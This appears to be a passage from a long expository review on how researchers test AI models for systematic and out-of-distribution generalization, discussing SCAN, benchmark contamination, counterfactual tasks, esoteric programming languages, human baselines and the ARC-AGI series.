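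The length split is fairer, since anyone who can walk around and can jump can do one after the other. But no training answer had more than 22 actions, so a network might also learn that answers never run longer than that. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce answers of the right length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping too early therefore caused much, but not all, of its failure.

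A test can also unfairly reward a model for using a rule that is too simple. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, point out that a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. A model that had seen only color adjectives and then called the elephant a small animal would be systematic but wrong. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) similarly warns that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization.

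### What people do with the same examples

A test of whether a system generalizes as its human partners expect should define H as the set of rules that people consider. Finding out which rules those are requires giving people the examples.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with an invented language. In the main task, 25 people saw 14 instructions, each with the row of colored circles it stood for. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. Participants had to work out three other words from examples:

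- "Dax fep" gave three red circles, so "fep" means "three times".
- "Wif blicket dax" gave green, red, green, so "blicket" puts the second color between two of the first.
- "Dax kiki lug" gave blue, red, so "kiki" reverses the order.

Participants then produced the circles for ten new instructions. Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" had appeared only on its own, but now it appeared in combinations such as "zup kiki dax", for which the correct answer is red, yellow. Participants gave the exact answer the rules require 80.7% of the time, after 14 examples rather than thousands.

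Their errors tended to follow patterns. Some people produced one circle for each word, as if "fep" were a color too. Others kept the colors in the order of the words, so that "zup kiki dax" became yellow, red. The examples had ruled out both readings, but the readings came from assumptions that usually work, since words often stand for one thing each and we often mention things in the order they happen.

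These assumptions were easier to see in another task, where 29 people guessed the meaning of seven instructions in unknown words without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave answers that fit all three assumptions: each word stands for one circle, the circles appear in the same order as the words, and different words have different meanings. A system that answered differently would break no rule, but it would surprise most of these people.

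Researchers therefore have to measure what answer people expect to a new combination. If a share h(a) of people give answer a, a system that gives a will agree with them and disagree with the remaining 1 − h(a). A system that always followed the rules in the main task would disagree with a participant about one time in five. The participant would usually be wrong, but a user who doesn't know that may still lose confidence in the system. People's own answers are also only a rough guide to what they expect from a machine, as He and colleagues found in a task about sharing money.

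Lake and Baroni also trained a standard Transformer to do the task, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. In each training episode, they gave the words new meanings, instead of keeping them fixed as in ordinary training, and showed the network a few examples along with the questions. Memorizing what "dax" meant in one episode would not help in the next, so the network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and combine them.

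According to a New York University press release by James Devitt, the trained network did as well as the participants, in some cases better, and both did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found only this one both systematic and flexible enough to resemble people. They present the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

The network's human-like mistakes are weaker evidence than its accuracy, because Lake and Baroni designed the training to reproduce human errors as well as successes. Its skill was also narrow, since it had practiced on many puzzles of the same type and still failed on SCAN's longer commands.

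A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that nobody doubted a network could be trained to behave systematically. The claim was that systematicity should follow from how a mind is built, as it does in a system of symbols and rules, and this network had it only because researchers chose its training for that purpose. This is a good reply if the question is whether networks explain the human mind. It matters less to a collaborator, who needs the system to behave systematically, whatever the cause. But she does need to know how far the behavior extends, and if it comes from training on one family of puzzles, success there is weak evidence of success on the next.

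*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, by Wilson and Frank (2026), makes a similar comparison in ordinary English. Participants learned an invented verb, "blork", by dragging nouns into the blanks of active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___" and getting feedback. They then filled in passive sentences such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___" without feedback. In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a pattern that no English verb follows. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which is a little like the English verbs "house" or "shelter".

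People placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones. In the experiment with white and red things, the data favored a statistical model with no difference between active and passive sentences by a factor of 16. Each experiment had 40 participants after Wilson and Frank excluded 16 people from the first and 22 from the second, mostly for not learning the active sentences. Excluding them is reasonable because someone who hasn't learned the verb has nothing to extend, but the result therefore describes only successful learners.

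Every language model Wilson and Frank tested did worse on the passives in both experiments. Some succeeded in a third experiment, in which people "blorked" beverages, so that the invented verb resembled "drink". Wilson and Frank conclude that people can extend a verb by its grammatical form alone, while the models need a known verb with a similar meaning.

The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems. The models also learned the verb by fine-tuning, which changes their weights, whereas a user who invents a term normally explains it in a prompt. A model might do better or worse with an explanation in a prompt. The experiment is good evidence that small models and people can learn the same sentences and extend them differently, but it doesn't show that a user of a current system will encounter this difference.

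### Models that may have seen the combinations

Researchers trained a network from scratch on SCAN, so they knew exactly which commands its training data contained. A large pretrained model's training data may already include the combinations used in a test. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this form of contamination "combination leakage".

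One response is to generate problems with so many possible combinations that the model can't have seen most of them. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *DecompSR*, built over five million spatial puzzles this way. A puzzle describes steps on a grid: B is above A, C is to the right of B, so where is C from A? The answer is "upper right". The program can change one thing at a time:

- The number of steps, from 1 to 100 in their experiments, tests productivity.
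- Invented words for the directions test systematicity.
- Different names for the points, or a different language, test substitutivity.
- Shuffled sentences and irrelevant facts test whether the model overgeneralizes from examples that were in order and had no distractions.

McPheat and colleagues found that language models struggled with longer chains and with made-up direction words, but handled changes of name and language better. A collaborator can use this finding to judge which changes are fairly safe to make and which call for a check.

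The invented words can also make a test unfair. Suppose an example in the prompt says that B is "blick" of A and C is "dap" of B, and gives C's position relative to A as "upper right". "Blick" could mean "above" and "dap" "right of", or the other way round. A model that picks the wrong meanings has made a reasonable guess, so a fair test needs another example that shows which meanings are correct.

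On longer chains, DecompSR can mark a model wrong for giving the answer a partner might expect. It counts "upper left" as correct for any point in that quadrant. If C is ten steps above A and one step to the left, many people would probably just say "above", but DecompSR would mark a model wrong for the same answer.

Xu and colleagues drop the split between training and test data. They show a model every case and ask it to write a program that produces them. In their task, the input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four of the cells. A program that has found the structure needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. Its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that has found nothing can list all 16 inputs with their full grids, giving a size of 16 × (4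 + 16) = 320. Each case the program gets wrong adds 20 to its size L, and the score is

100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

with sizes outside this range counted as 40 or 320. The average scores over 30 versions of each layout for four of the 11 models were:

| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
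| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The structure is equally simple in all four layouts, but the reasoning models mostly found it only when each letter controlled a row, and the grid is also written row by row in text.

On random cells, o3-mini's programs got only 0.07 of the 16 cases wrong on average, but they were almost complete lists of the cases. A user who checked only the answers, not the programs, would conclude that o3-mini had understood the pattern, and she might then expect it to handle a fifth letter. On rows, GPT-4o instead wrote short programs that looked like rules but got nearly every case wrong.

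But a program that simply lists all 16 cases is also correct. The model has seen every possible input, and the list and the rule agree on all of them, so the task doesn't require the rule. A low score may reflect a cautious choice rather than a failure to see the structure. The method avoids leakage, but it doesn't test how the model handles a case it hasn't seen, which is what a collaborator most wants to know. The models in the study all date from early 2025 or before.

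An and Du trained small Transformers on a language like SCAN and measured how well the network's internal representation of "jump twice" could be predicted from its representations of "jump" and "twice". When they added varying numbers of meaningless words to the training commands, this measure explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. If it worked as well on large models, users could use it to identify weak combinations before anyone tested them.

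Dhar and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They tested 12 older language models on adjectives and nouns and found that the information needed for the right answer was present inside the models to some extent, but the models often answered wrongly anyway. On the test that includes the small elephant, five of the 12 scored exactly 33.33%. If half the right answers are "yes", a model would get that score on this measure by giving the same answer every time. Those five models' answers may not have depended on the question at all, so their scores are weak evidence about whether they can combine meanings.

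### When the request doesn't name the steps

A SCAN command spells out what to do and in what order, but people often describe the result they want and leave the steps to the system. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that most tests of systematicity therefore leave out the hard part, which is working out those steps.

In their own test, TranSGrid, a model sees two boards of 36 digits and must find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. It can use ten kinds of move, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, and any sequence that works is correct. A later move can undo or hide part of what an earlier one did.

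Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers on 30 million examples that took one to nine moves. On an ordinary held-out test, in which the reference solutions took up to 12 moves, the largest model solved 79.6% of the boards. It solved 55.3% on TranSGrid, which covers the same range of lengths but has more combinations of moves that cancel each other's effects. Within TranSGrid, it solved 95.9% of boards with solutions of one to four moves, 54.3% with five to eight and 15.8% with nine to twelve. Training included solutions of five to eight moves, so length alone can't explain the failures.

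The researchers then made the task more like earlier ones, in one version by using moves that hardly interacted and in another by giving the model every move but the last. Either change brought the solve rate back to roughly where it was on the ordinary test. A system can therefore do well on a test like SCAN and still fail when it has to find the combination itself.

These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 88 million parameters, and they answered without working through intermediate steps. A current system could write a program to search for a solution. The finding about tests still applies, so someone who wants to know whether a system can rearrange a spreadsheet to match a sample should test it with samples, not step-by-step instructions.

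### Combining the parts outside the model

In current systems, much of the combining happens in the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) argues that a good harness can handle a new task by combining familiar pieces, so the model never has to process anything unfamiliar. The paper calls these pieces "locally in-distribution".

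Their main example is the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long document outside the model and gives the model only parts of it. The model writes code that cuts the document up, sends the pieces to further copies of a model, and combines the results. To sort 10,000 questions by topic, for instance, the code might send them out in batches of 50. With 80,000 questions, the code and the batch size could stay the same, and only the number of batches would grow.

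Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on tasks two to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones throughout training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped when the new tasks used the same method on a different subject. For example, after training to find texts in a similar writing style, the system got better at finding analogous math problems.

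This is promising evidence for productivity, the ability that SCAN's length split tests. But the explanation is partly circular. Zhang and colleagues call a prompt in-distribution if a language model can reasonably respond to it, and they check this by testing whether the model reliably solves the pieces. This makes success on familiar pieces true by definition, a problem shared by the rule that calls cases OOD whenever accuracy falls. The measured improvement on longer tasks doesn't depend on this definition.

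A system can also be unreliable even when each of its parts is reliable. Suppose a short task needs four calls to the model, each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. The system gets this task right 96% of the time. A task 64 times longer needs 256 calls, and the success rate falls to 8%. Errors matter less in tasks such as counting, where one mislabeled item changes the total only slightly.

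The approach also requires a task that can be split into independent parts. A question's topic doesn't depend on the other questions in the list, so a user who has seen the system sort a short list well has good reason to trust it with a longer one. But the moves in TranSGrid affect each other, and so do the clauses of a contract. If the harness sends each clause to a separate copy of the model, the system may miss that one clause cancels another, even if every copy summarizes its own clause correctly.

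## Testing models whose training data are unknown

Researchers can't hold one hospital's data or a combination of words out of a commercial model's training data, because the developer has already trained the model. Developers also usually keep the training data secret, and when they do, nobody outside the company can be certain that a test is out of distribution.

In *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, Saha and Choudhury (2025) expect this problem to get worse. Even when developers release a model's weights, outsiders usually don't know exactly which text went into pretraining, and the data for later stages of training are usually private. They also cite projections that language models will use up the public supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier.

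A tester may not know whether a model has seen a particular question, or whether it has seen many questions of the same kind. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, concerns only the first. An uncontaminated test therefore isn't necessarily out-of-distribution. For example, an algebra problem that a teacher made up this morning is uncontaminated, but any model trained on textbooks has seen many like it.

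How much contamination inflates a score depends on how the model learned from the test items. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. When they trained it to imitate the given answers, it got 64.2% of the test questions right, compared with 23.6% after the same training on separate questions. When they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only for reaching the right final answer, it got 74.0% whether it had trained on the test questions or the separate ones.

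Memorized answers therefore accounted for about 40 points, while practicing on the test questions helped no more than practicing on similar ones. But the model had scored 68.8% before any of this training. Imitating the answers lowered its score to 64.2%, so someone who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect contamination.

### Looking for signs of contamination

The most direct method is an overlap search, which checks the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't do it when the data are secret.

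Outsiders can sometimes find traces of the training data in a model's behavior. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Yonatan Oren and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark file. A model that wasn't trained on the file should give the questions no higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled order. For such a model, the published order has a 1% chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. But the test requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which companies often don't provide, and it can't detect questions that entered the training data separately.

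Testers can also use questions written after the developer stopped collecting data. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, keeps adding new ones for this reason. The method relies on the developer's stated cutoff date, which may not cover later stages of training, and a new question can closely resemble an old one. Difficulty can also change over time, so if a model gets 80% of last year's problems right and 65% of this year's, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

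Saha and Choudhury suggest testing models by having them predict what individual people will do next, since people keep producing new behavior. But they tried this on film ratings and listening histories that had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on those too.

A private test set doesn't need a cutoff date, because nobody can train on unpublished questions. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes.

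Finally, researchers can write new questions to match a public test and compare models' scores on the two. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of school math problems modeled on GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026). The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which researchers can check by giving both to people.

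All these methods except the overlap search can give useful evidence about a closed model, but they show at most that it hasn't seen the questions. A model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k probably hasn't just memorized GSM8K, but both tests contain the same familiar kind of problem.

### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can be hard to separate from other faults in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and automatic tests check the result. The original fixes are public, so a model trained on public code may have seen them.

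In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI's audit found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

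These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems. If those tests accept only the original fixes, a perfect programmer who has never seen the fixes will score about 84%, while a model that has memorized them can score 100%. A rising score could therefore mean that models are programming better or that they remember more of the fixes.

The two faults also need different remedies. Correcting the tests would not remove the contamination, and replacing the problems would help only if the new tests were written more carefully. But a faulty test can help reveal contamination. If it requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a model that chooses that name has probably seen the fix.

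### A statistical argument for unfamiliarity

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to show statistically that a set of images is out of distribution even for models whose training data are secret. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. The objects are common, such as cars, but they either are minor details of the scene or look unusual. Lin and colleagues reason that vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are trained less on such objects because the text mostly describes the main subject.

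The researchers found suitable cases using CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that score how well a label fits an image. They selected an object if its correct label got a very low score or another label scored higher. Objects selected using both models went into a hard set, and those selected using only one went into a simple set. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of ordinary questions correctly, 73.4% of those in the simple set and 65.1% of those in the hard set, where guessing would get 50%.

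The argument that these images are OOD has three steps:

1. The researchers took 50 open models whose known training data include COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They selected objects from COCO's training photographs in the same way and checked whether the training text for each photograph mentioned the object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that it did so at most 5% of the time.
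2. They compared these cases with the COCO cases in the benchmark and found the two sets statistically equivalent.
3. GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret, lost accuracy on the benchmark by amounts similar to two open models. The researchers concluded that the images are OOD for them as well.

The first step is real evidence because it doesn't depend on how well the models do. But COCO is only one source of training data, and a model may have learned about minor objects from other sources. Lin and colleagues also infer from the 49 successes that at least 89% of comparable open models would pass. This inference treats the 50 models as independent, but they come from about 14 families, and models in the same family usually share much of their data. Even if all 14 families passed, the same method would give a lower bound of only 77%.

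The third step could be criticized as circular, because it seems to classify images as OOD by the drop in accuracy. Lin and colleagues reply that they define OOD by how they built the data and what open models were trained on, and that the drop is only a "behavioral fingerprint" of OOD data.

This reply works for the open models. For the closed ones, the argument is weak, though not strictly circular. Familiar images that are hard to read would cause the same kind of drop. Suppose we initially think the images are equally likely to be unfamiliar to GPT-4o or familiar but hard to read. If we would expect a drop like this 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, seeing it should raise our belief that they are unfamiliar only from 50% to 51%.

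Accuracy also influenced the design of the benchmark. The researchers tried selecting the images with one to four scoring models. The vision-language models were mostly least accurate with two, which the researchers took as a sign that two came closest to those models' true OOD distribution. This choice treats the drop in accuracy as a measure of being OOD, and it probably makes the drop look larger than it would on unfamiliar images chosen another way.

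The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Prompting Gemini to work step by step shrank the gap between its accuracy on ordinary and hard images from 27.6 to 20.9 points, though its training data hadn't changed.

Better evidence would come from photographs in which the objects are equally small or hidden but the training text is likely to mention them. If models did well on those and badly on the benchmark, difficulty alone couldn't explain the gap. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4o can spot minor objects doesn't need to know why it got about a third of the hard questions wrong. But she can't assume it will fail in the same way on other unfamiliar images.

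### Changing a familiar task

Researchers can alter a task that a model has almost certainly seen, instead of looking for data it hasn't. They keep the reasoning the same and change something else, such as the wording, the numbers or a convention. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on features of the usual version. Some changes ought to make no difference, but Sharma and Chopra cite a finding that reordering the answer options in the MMLU benchmark can lower accuracy by up to 13%.

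Addition in base 9 is an example of a changed convention. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 15:

1. Add the last digits: 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the first digits and the carry: 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.
3. The answer is 43.

This works like ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands why carrying works can adapt the procedure, while someone who has only memorized sums will answer 42.

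Some sums can't show whether a model is adding in base 9 as instructed or in base 10 out of habit. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases because nothing needs carrying. About 24% of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers give the same answer in both bases, so a model that ignored the instruction would still score about 24% on a random sample. A good test leaves these pairs out and counts base-10 answers separately from other wrong answers. A base-10 answer suggests that the model fell back on habit, while a different wrong answer suggests that it tried to use base 9 and made a mistake.

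Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They altered 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess, and tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on the usual and altered versions. The models could often do the altered tasks to some extent, but they did substantially and consistently worse than on the usual ones. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models had interpreted the altered conditions correctly. In base 9, for instance, a model should answer that 20 comes after 18. If it gets this wrong, its wrong sums are weak evidence about its ability to reason.

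GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made smaller changes. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed. In another version, they added an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

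Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the drops from changing the numbers were small enough to be due to chance. A model that gets 90% of 100 questions right has a standard error of 3 points, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence of a real decline. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone. The drops from irrelevant remarks are too large to dismiss as chance, but they may occur because people usually mention only what matters. A reader told that some kiwis are small might reasonably wonder whether to leave them out of the count.

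These studies tested models that are now old. Current reasoning models could probably do base-9 addition easily. Counterfactual tasks can also become familiar, because the studies are public and newer models may have trained on similar tasks.

### Changing the subject or the rules after reinforcement learning

Researchers who don't know how a developer trained a model can still control any further training they give it. Chen and colleagues did this to test how far the benefits of reinforcement learning extend. They collected 44,785 problems from the benchmarks in their study and used a language model to place each one in a space where problems with similar meanings lie close together. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 problems from around the center of one cluster, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from that center.

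The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over the version without this training:

| Model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow range of problems can make a model worse at distant ones. The evidence for an actual loss is weak, because the 2.50-point loss is only two problems out of 80. If training changed the result on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of each gain would be about 5 points. The steady decline in gains with distance is better evidence, because if distance made no difference, the five gains would fall into this exact order only once in 120 times. Both models showed this order, but they took the same tests, so the second result adds less than an independent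 one would.

This test measures distance from the 2,000 added problems, not from everything Qwen2.5 had seen before, but that is enough to show how far the benefits of the new training extend. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could use the same method to find where the improvement ends.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each one stated a false mathematical rule and required the tested model to use it. One rule, for example, put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, which makes 10 − 2 × 3 equal 24 instead of 4. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the false rule.

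The 7B model, trained with reinforcement learning on MATH, scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The 3B model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In the order-of-operations example, the model used the standard rule instead of the new one. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite what they have memorized instead of reasoning.

The conclusion is too strong. The 7B model got two-fifths of the altered problems right, and an answer counted as right only if it used the new rule, so the model could often follow a new rule. The scores also don't distinguish ignoring a rule from trying to apply it and making a mistake. The comparison includes only models trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show that this training caused the drop, and the original Qwen2.5's score might have fallen just as far.

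Three PhD students reviewed 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so flawed problems can explain only a few points of the drop. However, the students checked whether the problems made sense and didn't measure how many people would solve them.

### Little-used programming languages

EsoLang-Bench tests a larger change. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are grids that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

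All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. They have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they used the number of code projects on GitHub tagged with each language as a rough guide to how much of that language the data might contain.

A model solved a problem only if its program passed all six tests. Every prompt included documentation for the language. In the basic version, the model got one attempt. In others, it saw three example programs, or it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. In some of the versions that allowed revisions, it also received a second model's comments.

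| Language | GitHub projects | Best score in one attempt, no examples | Best score by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the five rare languages, no model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest. Letting the models try each problem eight times barely helped. Sharma and Chopra report that example programs raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, though the gain calculated from their main table is only about 0.25.

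GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 11.2%, by solving nine problems in Befunge-98 when it could revise its programs. This figure is generous because the feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of the same six tests that decided the score. The fairest comparison allows one attempt in each language. Under that condition, GPT-5.4 scored 100% in Python and 2.5% in Befunge-98.

The models' failures also differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs the computer could read, but many did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. In Whitespace, models kept adding visible characters, even when the prompt told them not to.

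A score of zero in Whitespace, a language whose programs are made of invisible characters, may be weak evidence of poor programming ability. An appendix lists the example programs as solutions to problems in the test itself, such as printing "Hello World", although according to the main text they don't reveal any solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% just by copying the examples, but every model scored 0%. In that case, the models may have failed because they couldn't produce the invisible characters, not because they couldn't solve the problems.

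Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. Their results show that skill in Python doesn't carry over to these languages, which would surprise a user who thinks of programming as one general ability. The cause is less clear, because scores among the five rare languages don't follow the number of GitHub projects. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects, and better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace.

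The low scores may instead reflect that these languages are hard for everyone, as their inventors intended. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. But success at those tasks doesn't show how hard it is to write a sorting program in Brainfuck. The researchers acknowledge that a firm conclusion would require a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

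The models also had to write each program directly. A current system that can run code might write a translator from Python to Brainfuck and use that instead. This would be a good solution for a user, but it would test a different skill.

### Comparing the drop with people's

An altered task may also be harder or stranger for people. Most adults can easily add 27 and 15 in base 10, but they would be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. A drop in a model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model generalizes worse than a person. To find out, researchers need to give people both versions of the task too.

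Let M₁ and M₂ be the model's accuracy on the usual and altered versions, and H₁ and H₂ people's accuracy on the same questions. The difference in differences is

(M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂).

Suppose a model gets 98% of sums right in base 10 and 60% in base 9, while people get 96% and 80%. The model drops 38 points and people drop 16, so the model loses 22 points more than the added difficulty for people would explain. If each of the four scores comes from 100 independent answers, the standard error of this 22-point difference is about 6.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 35 points.

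Percentage points can mislead when the model and the people start from very different levels. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 99% to 90% and people's falls from 80% to 68%. The model loses fewer points, but its error rate rises tenfold, while people's error rate rises by 60%. On the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 100%, the model drops by 1.04 and people by only 0.37. Researchers should report all four accuracies as well as the difference, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

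People and models must also work under comparable conditions. People should have pencil and paper if the model can write out its steps, and the model should be able to run and fix its programs if people can.

EsoLang-Bench has no such baseline. One of its creators solved most of the problems in all five languages, using the same documentation as the models. This shows that a person can solve them, but the creator could also run each program to check it, and the paper doesn't compare the time or number of attempts with the models'. Programmers who know Python but not Befunge-98 might also score close to zero if they had one attempt and couldn't run their code.

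The results on the altered MATH problems also lack a human baseline. The 7B model lost 33.6 points. If people lost 5 points on the same problems, the model's drop would be 28.6 points larger than theirs, which would be strong evidence that it depends more on the usual rules than people do. If people lost 25 points, the difference would be only 8.6 points.

A human baseline shows whether a model handles a change to a task as well as people do, but a collaborator may expect more or less of a model than of a person. To measure whether the model's performance would surprise a collaborator, researchers can show participants its answers to the usual version of the task and ask them to predict its accuracy on the altered version. If participants see the model score 98% on arithmetic in base 10 and predict 90% in base 9, but it scores 60%, they have overestimated it by 30 percentage points. Their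 prediction would be just as wrong if people also scored 60% in base 9, because they were predicting the model's accuracy.

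## Testing on tasks invented for the purpose

An altered version of a familiar task is still mostly familiar, so researchers can instead invent tasks that no system has practiced and measure how quickly a system learns them. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" any level of skill. A program that plays chess well after 50 games has done something more impressive than one that needed 50 million. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, his measure for one task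 is

G / (P + E),

where P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, E is the experience it gets with the task, and G is how far the task goes beyond that experience.

Chollet defines all three using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. A practical test therefore has to keep P and E small and roughly equal for every test-taker. ARC keeps E small by giving only a few examples. To control P, it uses only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes. It avoids words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

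This works only if the system doesn't know more about the puzzles than people do. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has a much larger P, so its score will make it look like a faster learner than it is.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. A collaborator wants to know how many examples or corrections a system will need before it can do a new job, and she doesn't need to settle what intelligence is to ask that.

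### From puzzles to games

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the original test. Chollet designed 1,000 tasks by hand, published 400 and kept 600 hidden. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A simple task in this style might look like this:

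- In the first pair, the input has a blue ring and a solid yellow block. In the output, the hole in the ring is red.
- In the second pair, the input has a green ring and a solid blue block. Again, only the hole in the ring turns red.
- The test grid has a yellow ring, a green ring and a solid green block. The right answer fills both holes with red.

The second pair rules out the reading "put red inside blue shapes".

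The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on an average version 1 task and about 300 seconds on an average version 2 task.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and says the new format requires exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In the game tu93, for example, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

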